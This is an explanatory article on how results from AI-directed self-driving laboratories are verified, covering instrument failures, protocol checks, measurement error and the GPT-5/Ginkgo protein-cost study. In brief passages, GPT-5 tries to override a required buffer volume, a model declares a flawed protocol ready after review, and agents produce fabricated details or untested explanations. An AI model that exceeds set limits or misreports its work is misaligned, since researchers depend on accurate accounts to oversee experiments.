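# Verifying what happened in AI-directed laboratory experiments

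## How an automated laboratory turns an instruction into a reported result

In a self-driving laboratory, software selects experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the software uses the results to select the next ones. Most such laboratories work in chemistry, materials science and biology, on problems with far more possible recipes than people could test by hand. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to two earlier machines, Adam, which tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve, which screened compounds for drug discovery and used each batch of results to choose what to test next. King counts a laboratory as self-driving only if the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results are both part of a closed feedback loop, so having robots is not enough.

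Language models are now used in that loop. An AI research agent is a system, built on a language model, that plans, runs or analyses experiments and reports on them. When an agent does all of this, the same system picks the experiment, reads the data and writes the account of what happened, and an outsider needs some way to tell whether the account is true.

### One experiment from start to finish

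Suppose a laboratory wants to know how much magnesium salt to add to a mixture that makes protein outside living cells. The protein glows green under blue light, so a brighter sample contains more of it. The samples sit in small pits, called wells, in a plastic plate. A common plate has 384 wells. The machine details here come from a far larger version of this experiment, which Smith, Wong and colleagues ran and described in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

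The controlling software first writes a design that tests four magnesium concentrations in four wells each. The four wells at each concentration are replicates, which repeat the same condition to show how much results vary. The usual measure of that variation is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the replicates divided by their mean. The design also includes control samples, whose correct result the laboratory knows in advance. Here they are wells with known amounts of purified protein, and wells without DNA, which should stay dark. A checking program rejects any design the equipment cannot carry out, for example one that puts more than 20 microlitres into a well. Another program translates the design into machine commands, such as one to move 200 nanolitres from one numbered well to another.

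A dispenser then moves the liquids, and a robotic arm carries the plate to an incubator, where it stays at 30 °C for 20 hours. The sample is now whatever mixture the well actually contains. A plate reader shines blue light on each well and measures the green light that comes back, in arbitrary fluorescence units.

Software converts that signal into a protein concentration using a standard curve, which it fits to the wells of known concentration. If the curve is a straight line with slope *m* and background *b*, a signal *F* corresponds to a concentration *c* = (*F* − *b*)/*m*. With a background of 2,000 units and a slope of 20,000 units per gram per litre, a signal of 12,000 units means 0.5 grams per litre. The software uses the same *m* and *b* for every well on the plate, so an error in the curve shifts all the values together.

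The last steps are interpretation and writing. The software compares the averages and concludes, say, that 8 millimolar magnesium works best. An agent may add an explanation for the result. The conclusion goes into a database, a notebook entry or a paper. It also determines what the next plate tests, which might be finer steps around 8 millimolar.

### Ground truth, record and report

Ground truth is what physically happened in the experiment, such as what liquid reached the well and what protein formed there, regardless of what anyone recorded or reported. The record is the raw data, instrument logs, images and sample identities captured while the experiment ran. The report is what the agent or laboratory says happened.

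Any two of these can disagree. Smith and colleagues planned 20-hour incubations, but some ran for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. A time-stamped log records the actual duration, but an agent that copies the planned duration into its notebook will report 20 hours. The record can also be wrong or incomplete. A dispenser's log may show only that the machine finished a command without raising an error, not how much liquid it dispensed.

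Four kinds of fault open these gaps. In the magnesium experiment they might look like this:

| Fault | Ground truth | Record | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | The well got half the magnesium and made little protein | A command for the full dose; a correct low reading | "The full dose gives a low yield" |
| Measurement error | 0.50 g/L of protein | 0.60 g/L | 0.60 g/L |
| Misreading | Warmer wells at the plate's edge made more protein | Correct readings, with well positions | "More magnesium raised the yield" |
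| Fabrication | Two replicates | Two readings | "Mean of four replicates" |

An execution error is a difference between the instructed physical action and the one performed. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory experiments in Toronto in which an agent measured 28 small reactions. Most of them compared chemicals that might turn a simple starting material into a dye. Two wells gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed sample transfers, in which the instrument does not draw up a proper sample.

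The same campaign has a clear case of measurement error, the difference between a measured value and the true value. The best results from three of the six chemical systems were between 6.8% and 8.2% of the top well's product signal. Liu and colleagues put the uncertainty of each measurement at about 13%. If the errors are independent, the difference between two such values is uncertain by about 18%, nearly as much as the gap of about 19% between the lowest and highest of the three. They were right not to rank the three systems, especially as each condition had only one well.

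A misreading is a wrong conclusion drawn from real data. Anthropic described one in August 2026, when it previewed a standard that lets agents operate laboratory devices. Protein samples had foamed and caused errors, and researchers at the drug company Genentech had to guide Claude to recognize these as physical failures, not software bugs.

Fabrication is a reported method, dataset or value that does not match what was done or obtained, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. In computational work, for example, Sakana AI lists inaccurate citations and duplicated figures among the known faults of its AI Scientist system, which runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. These faults are much less serious than an invented dataset. Fabrication can also be close to misreading. An agent that gives the wrong reason for a real measurement has misread it, but if the agent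 also claims to have tested that reason when it ran no such test, it has fabricated the test.

Provenance is the documented chain from a reported value back to the sample, instrument and processing steps that produced it. A trace log is the full record of an agent's actions, code and tool outputs during a task. Independent verification is a check that uses evidence or measurements the reporting agent did not produce and could not alter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, similarly counts an outcome as verifiable only if it can be checked against evidence outside the model's own narrative.

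### Two kinds of controlling software

The older kind is the optimisation algorithm. Many laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, in which the program fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each untried recipe *x*, the model gives a predicted yield μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*). One simple rule picks the recipe with the highest μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*), where κ sets how strongly the search favours recipes with uncertain yields. With κ = 1, a recipe with a predicted yield of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.02 scores 0.52, while one with a predicted yield of 0.45 and an uncertainty of 0.10 scores 0.55, so the program tries the second.

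Such a program receives only numbers. A blocked nozzle, a foaming sample and a bad recipe are all recorded as a low yield, unless someone has built in a separate test for faults. The program also writes no prose, so it cannot misdescribe its methods.

Language-model agents have a much broader scope. King describes language models as interfaces among scientists, software, databases and equipment. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) built an agent that turns plain-language requests into machine protocols. It succeeded on the first attempt 97% of the time, but all three test laboratories were simulations, so the figure measures protocol writing, not the physical movement of liquid.

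The Toronto agent used the extra information to qualify its results. In the weakest wells, it found an isotope pattern that did not fit the expected product, attributed this to an overlapping impurity, and reported those yields as upper limits. A program that received only the yields would have treated them as accurate. It is less clear whether agents also search better. When Liu and colleagues replayed the archived data in 23 simulated campaigns, the agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, against an average of 14.5 for a random order. They did not run a Bayesian optimiser for comparison. An agent can also set up and supervise an optimiser.

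An agent adds two steps, interpreting the measurements and writing the report, and a true measurement can become a false statement at either step.

### What people still do

In 2026, people still choose the question. Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo Bioworks told Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, that humans set the objective and the limits in the GPT-5 work, the model worked out the details of the designs, and the automated laboratory ran them. People also prepared and loaded the reagents. In Toronto, chemists prepared the reaction plate, approved the limits of the campaign and switched on the agent's access to the instrument. The agent could then work alone for long stretches. During the longest gap between researchers' messages, which lasted 8 hours 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

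Much of the work still left to people is mundane. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that "closed-loop" means no human intervention, but that restocking and maintenance often aren't counted. People must also program the procedures in advance, according to *LabApprentice* (2026), which proposes that agents write and revise them, using instrument readings to check each step. People handle breakdowns too. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes nights at Berkeley's A-Lab when a rack jams or a sample spills and the robots halt. A sleeping graduate student then gets an alert and logs in to look through the cameras.

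Agents are taking over fault diagnosis from humans, but unevenly. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) reports physical tests with dyed water. In one, a human operator had to find the root cause of a fault, while in another the agent traced root causes itself and the human only decided which limitations to accept.

The manual steps also leave gaps in the record. Liu and colleagues list as future work a single event log covering sample preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions. Without such a log, an error in a hand-mixed stock solution may leave no trace in the files that the agent reads.

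### How small error rates compound

Suppose the path from design to report has six steps, each right 98% of the time, and the steps fail independently. The chance that all six are right is 0.98^6, or about 89%, so roughly one result in nine contains an error even though each step looks reliable. Five rounds of the loop have 30 steps, and the chance that all of them are right is about 55%. For all six steps in a round to be right 99% of the time, each could fail only about once in 600 runs.

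Steps often don't fail independently. If each step still succeeds 98% of the time but all the failures occur in the same runs, the chance of a clean run rises to 98%. If no two failures ever occur in the same run, the chance is 88%. The figure that assumes independence is therefore already close to the worst case for a single run.

Checks catch fewer errors when they fail for the same reason. Two checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same errors. Four replicates from one badly mixed stock will agree closely and all be wrong. A second agent built on the same language model may accept the same bad explanation as the first, and Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents.

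The 98% figure for a step assumes that its input is sound, but a false value from one round is used to choose the next experiment and can distort later decisions. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep measurements, calibration and sample histories traceable.

### Whether a physical experiment verifies itself

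Some developers and investors think that physical laboratories largely escape the problem. Periodic Labs is a start-up building laboratories for AI systems to run, and Contrary Research quotes its view that "the ground truth is the experiment". The investment firm a16z goes further, saying that if you predict a material's properties and then synthesise it, "you know definitively whether you were right". King says more carefully that nature is honest in the sense that the physical world is not trying to mislead the experimenter, though observations may be noisy and models incomplete.

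A language model's persuasive writing may convince a human reviewer or another model, but it does not affect whether a film conducts electricity.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, accept that much. Their survey ranks checks in eight tiers by how sound they are and how hard it is for an agent to influence them. Formal proof checkers are in the first tier, executable tests in the second, and physical instruments and simulators in the third. Human expert judgment is in the sixth, and a model's own opinion is in the last. In a closed laboratory loop, they write, "it is the physical experiment that does the verifying". But they conclude that such laboratories "relocate the verification problem rather than solving it outright".

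An instrument measures one property of one sample, and that property may be only a stand-in for the one of scientific interest. The result may not hold outside the range of conditions tested. A material can be mistaken for another if no instrument in the loop can detect the feature that distinguishes them. An agent can also follow a correct protocol, obtain a real measurement and attach an invented explanation, because the assay shows only whether a result occurred, not why.

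Ding and colleagues classified 24 working systems, mainly computational, and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. They call some of their rates directional because a second reviewer agreed less often on autonomy, novelty checks and the selection of results. Their argument about physical laboratories rests on individual examples, but it hardly needs the statistics, since a fluorescence reading cannot show why magnesium helped.

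The experimental outcome itself may be unreliable. A synthesis tests a prediction only if the robot made the intended mixture and the instrument identified the product correctly. If the dispenser delivered half the intended magnesium, even an accurate plate reader measurement describes the wrong mixture.

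## Whether the equipment did what it was told

A "command completed" message from a liquid handler means only that the machine's motors moved as commanded. In the usual design, a motor moves a piston, which moves air, which pulls liquid into a disposable plastic tip. The controller counts the motor's steps, so if the tip has fallen off or hangs just above the liquid, the log entry is the same as for a successful transfer.

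Many academic laboratories have no sensor that could show that entry to be wrong. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Opentrons OT-2 as the open-source liquid handler that academic self-driving laboratories use most. The robot can't sense liquid levels or monitor what a tip takes up and releases, and the only errors it reports are software exceptions. The times in its log also need correcting, because the robot's clock and the workstation's typically differed by about 25 seconds in the paper's setup.

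Some failures are obvious, like the jams and spills that stop the robots at Berkeley's A-Lab overnight. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that staff there once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so the robots could start it. A halt delays the work, and a half-finished sample may sit for hours until someone wakes up, but nobody mistakes the halt for a result. Failures that let the run finish are harder to deal with.

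### What each failure leaves behind

| Failure | Command log | Where a trace may appear |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong volume | Completed | Weight or colour of the dispensed liquid; scatter between replicates |
| Air drawn instead of liquid | Completed | Pressure inside the pipette; an empty tip on camera |
| Reagent precipitated in its stock | Completed, correct volume | Visible solids; scatter between replicates |
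| Missing labware | Completed, or a collision | A photograph of the robot's work surface |
| Two identical plates swapped | Completed | Barcodes, if the machine reads them |
| Incubation overran | Actual start and end times | The log itself |

A volume error causes scatter between replicates only if it varies from well to well. If a reagent precipitates, the machine still moves the right volume, but the liquid no longer contains the right amount of reagent, so even a perfect volume sensor would not detect the problem.

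Timing overruns are the easiest deviation to document, but the record helps only if it reaches whoever interprets the data. In the GPT-5 protein work, besides the overruns, Smith and colleagues incubated some sets of plates for only 6 hours, with shaking, depending on which instruments were free. GPT-5 did not receive the actual times until the fourth of six rounds. For the first 242 of the 480 plates, its data file contained only protein concentrations, so it could have attributed the effect of a longer incubation to a recipe.

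### Checks before a run

The simplest check is a schema, a set of rules that a design file must satisfy. Smith and colleagues' schema covered the plate layout, the number of replicates, the controls, the permitted volumes and the reagents in stock. They asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some failed. Such a schema will still pass a design that is feasible but scientifically useless.

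In the first three rounds, a second language model also reviewed the designs, scoring each one in the role of a principal investigator, but the best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores. Costs kept falling in the next two rounds, when nobody scored the designs.

Scientific rules can be specific to one kind of experiment. A PCR test, which copies a stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect, normally includes a control without any DNA. If the robot uses the same tip for a DNA sample and then for the control, it can carry DNA over and ruin the control. The code is valid and the robot runs it without error, so a simulator that checks only syntax would not catch the mistake.

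Setty and colleagues wrote 22 rules of this kind and had language models check 24 robot protocols against them. They had planted one error in each of 13 protocols and taken the other 11 from Opentrons' own tutorials and protocol library. They scored the checker by F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of errors correctly flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect checker scores 1. The best models reached 0.97, and a free open-weight model did as well as the best commercial one. Two of the 11 supposedly correct protocols reused tips in a way that broke the rules, and the 0.97 counts those as real errors. The test favors the checker, since every planted error broke a rule on the checker's own list. Setty and colleagues present the score as a measure of coverage of known rules, not as a rate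 for catching unforeseen mistakes.

Another system, *LabCompiler* (2026), repairs defects in a written protocol before it produces code for the machines, and assigns people the steps that no machine can do.

#### Digital twins

*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin, or virtual copy, of a laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory. The team built it from design models of the laboratory's robots, adding solid surfaces and working joints. The software that controls the real robots sends the same commands to the simulated ones. If an arm hits something unexpected, reaches for an absent plate or can't reach a position, the run stops and the language model that wrote the protocol gets an error message in plain English.

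Hsu and colleagues gave six models the steps of a PCR experiment to turn into robot commands. Only GPT-5 made no mistakes on its first attempt. The other five forgot to open the heating device and the plate reader before the arm inserted a plate, which could have damaged the equipment in the real laboratory. Given the simulator's error messages, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on the second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash needed a third, because they fixed the error only for the device named in the message and then hit it again at the next device. All six models date from 2025, so these error rates may be out of date.

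The third protocol from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest model, passed every simulated check but left out the step of peeling the seal off the plate before the final reading. Even if the arm had made every movement correctly, the plate reader would have produced bad data. The twin, which simulates no liquids, chemistry or biology, could not detect the missing step, and a researcher had to point it out.

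Some digital twins keep track of liquids. VERID, a control system described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, records the expected contents of every well and requires each block of commands to pass a simulation before the robots receive it. If a tip draws air instead of liquid, the twin's record will be wrong until a sensor reading corrects it.

#### Errors in the recipe itself

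In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents get chemical amounts and steps wrong. Their system, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a chemist's request into instructions for a commercial robot, Big Kahuna. They ran 20 versions of the agent ten times each on five experiments, and compared the resulting protocols with correct ones they had written by hand. They did not use the robot for this comparison.

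For the amounts, they took the root-mean-square difference between the agent's values and the correct ones, and divided it by the range of the correct values:

nRMSE = √(mean of (agent's amount − correct amount)²) / (largest − smallest correct amount)

The best version scored about 0.03, so its typical error was 3% of the range. An average like this can hide a large error in a single vial. If 99 amounts in 100 were exact and the other one was off by 30% of the range, the score would also be 0.03.

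Some errors occurred because the agents misunderstood the request. Agents built on GPT-4o, which doesn't reason step by step before it answers, treated a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate as the pure chemical. In another experiment, an agent queried its calculation tool for "ammonia" when the request specified 28% ammonia solution, and so used the wrong concentration. No sensor on the robot would catch either mistake, because the robot would dispense what the protocol specified.

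Two kinds of automatic review helped. A fixed checklist of points such as units and delays improved the sequence of steps. An open-ended review improved the amounts more, reducing the error by 37% in the weakest version and by more than half in the others. The open-ended review always used a reasoning model, which was stronger than some of the agents it checked, so the gain may come more from the better model than from the review itself.

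An expert engineer who worked with the agent improved most results, but overlooked missing stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plates, and an unnecessary delay that made the timers in a timed experiment useless. People who knew little chemistry made some protocols worse than those the agent produced alone.

The final paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in June 2026, according to PNNL (2026). Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the robot fully executed two of the five experiments. The instruction files for the first four loaded every time, and the file for the fifth occasionally had problems. Loading a file shows that the machine can read it, which is a much weaker result than a finished experiment.

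Hsu and colleagues switched off the simulator to test what happens when a model can rely only on its own review. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that put two plates in the same plate reader. When asked to look for mistakes, the model identified the conflict and moved one plate to a transfer station. This blocked the station for the other plate, a problem the model identified when asked again. After a final review, it reported that the protocol was ready, but the arm would still have pushed plates into closed devices and handed them over in the wrong orientation.

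That result came from one model on one deliberately difficult plan. In the separate stage of planning the PCR experiment in plain English, Hsu and colleagues tested five models in four setups each, with up to three rounds of correction. GPT-5 produced a correct plan in all four setups, Claude Opus 4.1 in one, and the other three models in none. The comparison favors GPT-5 because the answer key was a plan that GPT-5 had written in one of those setups and a biologist had approved. Some of the other models' remaining errors were only in how the steps were formatted.

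### Checks during and after a run

A protocol can pass all of these checks and still run on a robot that someone has loaded wrongly. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to compare images from an ordinary webcam, pointed at the robot's work surface, or deck, with the protocol. On a correctly loaded deck, 95.1% of 348 identifications matched the protocol. In a second test, with three camera positions and two kinds of lighting, 97.7% of 2,156 matched.

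These figures mostly measure false alarms, because the decks were set up correctly and each mismatch was the software's mistake. They don't show how often it would notice a misplaced plate. Qiu and colleagues list recording real setup mistakes as future work. The errors also clustered. From one camera position, the software misidentified an aluminium block in all 25 frames under one kind of lighting and identified it correctly in all 25 under the other, so taking more pictures in the same light would not have helped. The system can't measure volumes, spot a single missing tip or stop a run.

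Tecan, which makes more expensive liquid handlers, sells a deck camera that compares each photograph with a stored one. Qiu and colleagues note that its manual lists several differences the camera can't detect, including a plate rotated by 180 degrees. If someone turns a 384-well plate around between filling and reading, the first well takes the place of the last, and each real measurement is matched to the wrong recipe. An asymmetric layout can expose this error. On the Ginkgo plates, protein standards fill the first three columns, so they would appear in the last three if a plate were turned.

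#### Pressure and cameras at the tip

Machines from Hamilton and Tecan, in the price range of about $100,000 to $300,000, can monitor pressure as they pipette. Hamilton's system records a curve of pressure against time for every channel and compares it with the range expected for that type of liquid. Air flows into a tip with little resistance, so the pressure barely changes, while a clog makes it fall sharply. A curve of the right shape is good evidence that the tip took up some liquid but poor evidence of which liquid, since two salt solutions of similar thickness give similar curves.

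Setty and colleagues tried to get comparable information for the OT-2 from a webcam. Their software takes four pictures of each transfer, from drawing up the liquid to just after its release, and compares them with a statistical model of normal transfers. If a case is unclear, it sends the pictures to a vision-language model, which can interpret images. The system then pauses the robot, on average about 13 seconds later. They tested it live with planted faults, five times for each condition:

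| Planted fault | Caught by the standard system | Caught when the vision-language model checks every transfer |
|---|---|---|
| No tip | 5 of 5 | – |
| Partial dispense, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5, at low confidence |

Five trials are very few, since a detector that catches only half of all faults would catch all five about 3% of the time. The result for water is more informative because many laboratory reagents are just as transparent.

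In a larger test on recorded transfers, the statistical model alone had an F1 of 0.71 with a pipette for volumes up to 1,000 microlitres, and 0.47 with one for up to 20. The 0.71 is slightly below the 0.73 that a program would have scored by flagging every transfer, since 36 of the 62 were planted failures. The model gave a failed transfer a higher anomaly score than a normal one in about 80% of random pairs, which is a better guide to its performance. It can tell the two apart, but not well enough to work unattended.

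False alarms matter more when failures are rare, as they are in real use. Suppose one transfer in 100 fails, and a detector catches 80% of failures but also flags 10% of good transfers. In 10,000 transfers, it raises 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones.

#### Weighing and dye tests

Weighing is the standard way to check a pipette. A microlitre of water weighs about a milligram, so an operator dispenses water onto a balance many times and calculates the average error and the spread. *RoboCulture* (2025), which describes a robot that tends cell cultures, reports that the robot's pipette was at least as accurate as experienced people when tested under ISO 8655-6, the international standard for this method. The test is done with water, usually before the experiment, so it can't show how much liquid a particular well received during the experiment, or how accurately the pipette dispenses a thick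 or foaming reagent.

Very small volumes are hard to weigh. The 200 nanolitres of magnesium solution in the earlier example would weigh about 0.2 milligrams, and some would evaporate on the balance. A dye test works better at this scale. The machine dispenses a coloured solution into every well, and a plate reader measures how much light each well absorbs, which is proportional to the amount of dye at moderate concentrations. One reading covers the whole plate and can reveal a blocked nozzle or a column of wells that received too little liquid. Because the dye is a substitute for the real reagent, the test won't find a precipitate in the magnesium stock.

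### The GPT-5 and Ginkgo study

Smith and colleagues used several of these checks on a large scale. In six rounds over six months, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed plates of protein-making mixtures for Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston, aiming to make a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. Each plate tested 78 recipes in four replicates. It also had 15 known concentrations of the purified protein in triplicate, and positive and negative controls. The laboratory measured fluorescence once before incubation, to confirm that the standards were in place and the cell extract had been added. This reading would not reveal a missing salt, because salts don't fluoresce.

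The paper reports 29,527 unique recipes, but its counts for the six rounds sum to 28,008. Recipes repeated between rounds can't explain the gap, because they would make the true total smaller than the sum. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main results.

#### Fixing the replicates

GPT-5 wrote notebook entries on each batch of data, and in early ones it criticised the disagreement between replicates, which had coefficients of variation above 40%. Ginkgo's staff tested the reagents by hand for precipitation and dispensing errors. They diluted the magnesium and potassium salts so that the acoustic dispenser, which ejects droplets with pulses of sound, could transfer them more accurately. To reduce precipitation, they also switched to a shorter-chain maltodextrin and made the tyrosine stock more alkaline.

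The median coefficient of variation (CV) per plate fell to 17%, and 90% of the plates in the initial screening were below 30%. The standard error of a four-well mean is the CV divided by √4, so it fell from at least 20% to 8.5%. The replicates revealed the variation and the agent recognized it, but people had to go and look to tell a precipitate from a bad droplet.

#### Two flawed plates

Smith and colleagues write that hallucinations were rare, affecting less than 1% of the executed designs. They found two flawed plates among 480, and noticed both only after the laboratory had run them. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the required 2 microlitres of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells ended up with more than the permitted 20 microlitres. The staff then tightened the schema. In the other, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of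 a thousand. The wells contained only glucose and ribose, with no building blocks for RNA, and made no protein.

The equipment followed its instructions in both cases, so these were design errors that no pressure sensor would have found. The 480 plates had already passed the schema, so the 0.4% is the rate of flaws that the schema missed and someone later noticed. A plate with no protein is easy to notice, but a plate with one reagent at half the intended concentration would probably look like a set of mediocre recipes.

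The "less than 1%" figure also doesn't cover hallucinations in GPT-5's interpretations, because nobody counted how many of the notebook's claims were wrong. GPT-5's explanation for spermidine, for example, was that it raises yields by stabilising nucleic acids and ribosomal function. Smith and colleagues considered the model's explanations plausible but in need of further experiments.

#### The 40% cost reduction

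The headline result is a cost of $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. The $422 comes from follow-up tests that people ran by hand, in 2-millilitre tubes, on recipes selected by the automated search. The $698 is calculated from Olsen's published costs and yield, and Smith and colleagues' table has no measurement of the older recipe in Ginkgo's own laboratory.

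Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by its yield. The older recipe costs $1,676 per litre, and Olsen reported a yield of 2.4 grams per litre, which gives $698 per gram. The new recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, which implies that the mixture cost about $1,283 per litre. The mixture was therefore 23% cheaper, and the rest of the saving came from a 27% higher yield. At the older yield of 2.4 grams per litre, the new recipe would cost about $535 per gram, a saving of 23% instead of 40%.

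The two laboratories used different batches of cell extract and different reaction volumes, 15 microlitres for Olsen and 20 for Ginkgo. Running both recipes side by side with the same extract would show how much of the higher yield comes from the recipe.

GPT-5 is only partly responsible even for the lower cost per litre. Cell extract and DNA make up over 90% of the older recipe's cost. The new recipe has 25% extract instead of 30%, and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of 8.7, but Ginkgo's protocol dispensed these standard amounts into every reaction. If the reported reagent costs of $60 and $26 per gram refer to these same two recipes, the other reagents account for only about $65 of the $393 saved per litre. GPT-5 deserves credit for finding mixtures that gave a high yield with less extract and DNA, but it did not cut the price of the ingredients by 40%.

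Changes made by staff make it even harder to tell what caused the improvement. After the third round, Ginkgo switched to a different DNA template and improved the preparation of the extract. In the next round, GPT-5 also gained internet access, data analysis tools, fuller experimental records and Olsen's paper. Costs then dropped sharply and yields jumped, but the effects of these changes can't be separated because they came together. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) mentions the computer, the browser and the papers in its account of the record, and says in its limitations that protocol improvements and reagent handling required human oversight. Its list of contributions credits six people with remote monitoring of the laboratory and eight with loading and unloading it.

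#### From plates to tubes

The $422-per-gram recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes, 0.66 in 96-well plates and 0.29 in the 384-well plates used for the search. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to oxygen, which reaches the liquid more easily in wider vessels. At 0.29 grams per litre, the same mixture costs about $4,400 per gram. Of the six top recipes, the two cheapest in tubes had the lowest yields in 384-well plates. An accurate plate reading can therefore be a poor guide to the yield in a tube, which is a good reason to repeat the best recipes in the format where they will be used.

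For 384-well plates, the paper highlights another recipe, which yielded 0.72 grams per litre, 188% above an estimate of 0.25 for Olsen's. The standard deviation over eight replicates was 0.38, or 53% of the mean. If the replicates are independent, the standard error of the mean is about 0.13, so the recipe probably beats 0.25, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The highest plate yield among the six, 0.78, had a standard deviation of 0.58, and picking the best of thousands of noisy values tends to select values that are high by chance.

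## Measurement error and its effect on automated searches

Even if a well holds exactly the mixture the design called for, the plate reader can return the wrong number. The simplest model of that number is

measured value = true value + bias + noise

Noise changes at random from one measurement to the next, while bias stays the same. If the noise in one measurement has a standard deviation σ, the mean of *n* independent replicates has a standard error of σ/√*n*, so four replicates halve the noise. They leave the bias untouched. The typical total error of the mean is

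√(bias² + σ²/*n*)

The median noise on Ginkgo's plates after the reagent fixes was 17%. With that noise and a bias of 10%, the total error is about 20% for one measurement, 13% for the average of four and 10% for the average of a hundred.

Replicates capture variation only from the steps that are repeated. Reading one well four times shows the instrument's noise, while filling four wells and reading each one also shows the dispenser's errors. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, count differences between samples of the same recipe as noise, along with instrument fluctuations and the uncertainty that automated data analysis adds. A coefficient of variation is hard to interpret unless the laboratory also states which steps it repeated.

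### Drift, saturation and failed sensors

Drift is a bias that changes over time, for example as a lamp ages or a reagent decays. Saturation occurs when samples exceed the instrument's range and all give the same reading. When a sensor fails outright, its output does not depend on the sample.

Plate readers often measure absorbance in units of optical density (OD), where the fraction of light that gets through is 10^(−OD). At an OD of 4, only one part in 10,000 reaches the detector. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a reader with a range of 0 to 4 but list its accuracy only up to 3. For violet light at ODs up to 2, the tolerance is 1.5% of the reading plus 0.010, so a reading of 1.0 can be off by 2.5% and a reading of 0.1 by more than 11%.

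| Error | What replicates on one plate show | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Scatter | Replicates |
| Constant bias | Nothing | An independent standard; a blank, if the bias is a background signal |
| Drift | Usually nothing | The same standard in every batch |
| Saturation | Unusually close agreement | A calibration curve that flattens at the top; diluting the sample |
| Sensor failure | Scatter if it comes and goes, otherwise nothing | Standards and blanks with impossible values; the instrument's own pressure or lamp records |

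A calibration curve is only as accurate as its standards. If a standard labelled 1.00 gram per litre contains 0.90, every sample on the plate will read about 11% too high. Measuring more standards from the same bottle will not reveal the error, but measuring one from another supplier might.

A blank lacks the substance of interest, so its signal is background. The best blank contains everything else in the recipe, because other ingredients may fluoresce too. If the blank omits a fluorescent ingredient whose amount varies between recipes, the resulting bias also varies, and the search will drift toward recipes that contain more of that ingredient.

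Run order matters when an instrument drifts. Suppose a plate reader loses 1% of its signal with each plate, and a laboratory tests ten magnesium doses in increasing order, one per plate. The highest dose will look about 9% worse than the lowest even if dose has no effect, and the replicates won't reveal the error because those on the same plate will agree. If the laboratory instead spreads each dose over several plates in random order, the drift will appear as scatter among the replicates of each dose.

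A self-driving laboratory can randomise the order within a batch but not across the whole campaign, since the software picks later recipes on the basis of earlier results. Those later recipes should be better, so drift can look just like progress. If the signal creeps up by 2% a round, the sixth round will show a 10% improvement even if the recipes are no better. A standard repeated in every round separates the two, and the laboratory can rescale its results:

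corrected value = measured value × (standard's reference value / standard's reading in that batch)

If the standard falls from 1.00 to 0.90, dividing by it corrects a sample reading of 0.81 to 0.90. Division works for a change in sensitivity, but a change in background needs subtraction, and a blank helps to tell which has happened. The correction also passes the standard's noise on to every sample in the batch. Averaging four control wells with a CV of 17% would add a shared error of 8.5%, nearly as large as the 10% drift in this example.

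### Noise, drift and failures in working laboratories

*Programmable Light-Driven Color Tuning of Perovskite Quantum Dots* describes a physical laboratory that makes tiny light-emitting crystals. The team ran one fixed recipe five times, with a random recipe between runs. The coefficients of variation (CVs) were below 1.3% for the wavelength of the light, 1.8% for the efficiency of emission and 1.5% for the width of the spectrum, with no sign of drift. These are very good figures, but a CV makes variation in wavelength look small because it is divided by a mean far from zero. For blue light at 460 nanometres, 1.3% is about 6 nanometres.

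Biological measurements are usually noisier. In *Machine learning-led semi-automated medium optimization reveals salt as key for flaviolin production*, a team optimizing the growth medium for pigment-making bacteria first filled a plate with 48 replicates and found that three or four were enough for a coefficient of variation typically below 10%. They also ran the original medium in every cycle, and after five or six cycles its output had stayed within the 10% noise. They had deliberately varied the composition of those controls by 10%, so they could have missed a drift of a few percent. A year later, different users repeated the protocol with fresh stocks and got similar results, which is stronger evidence than any number of replicates on one day.

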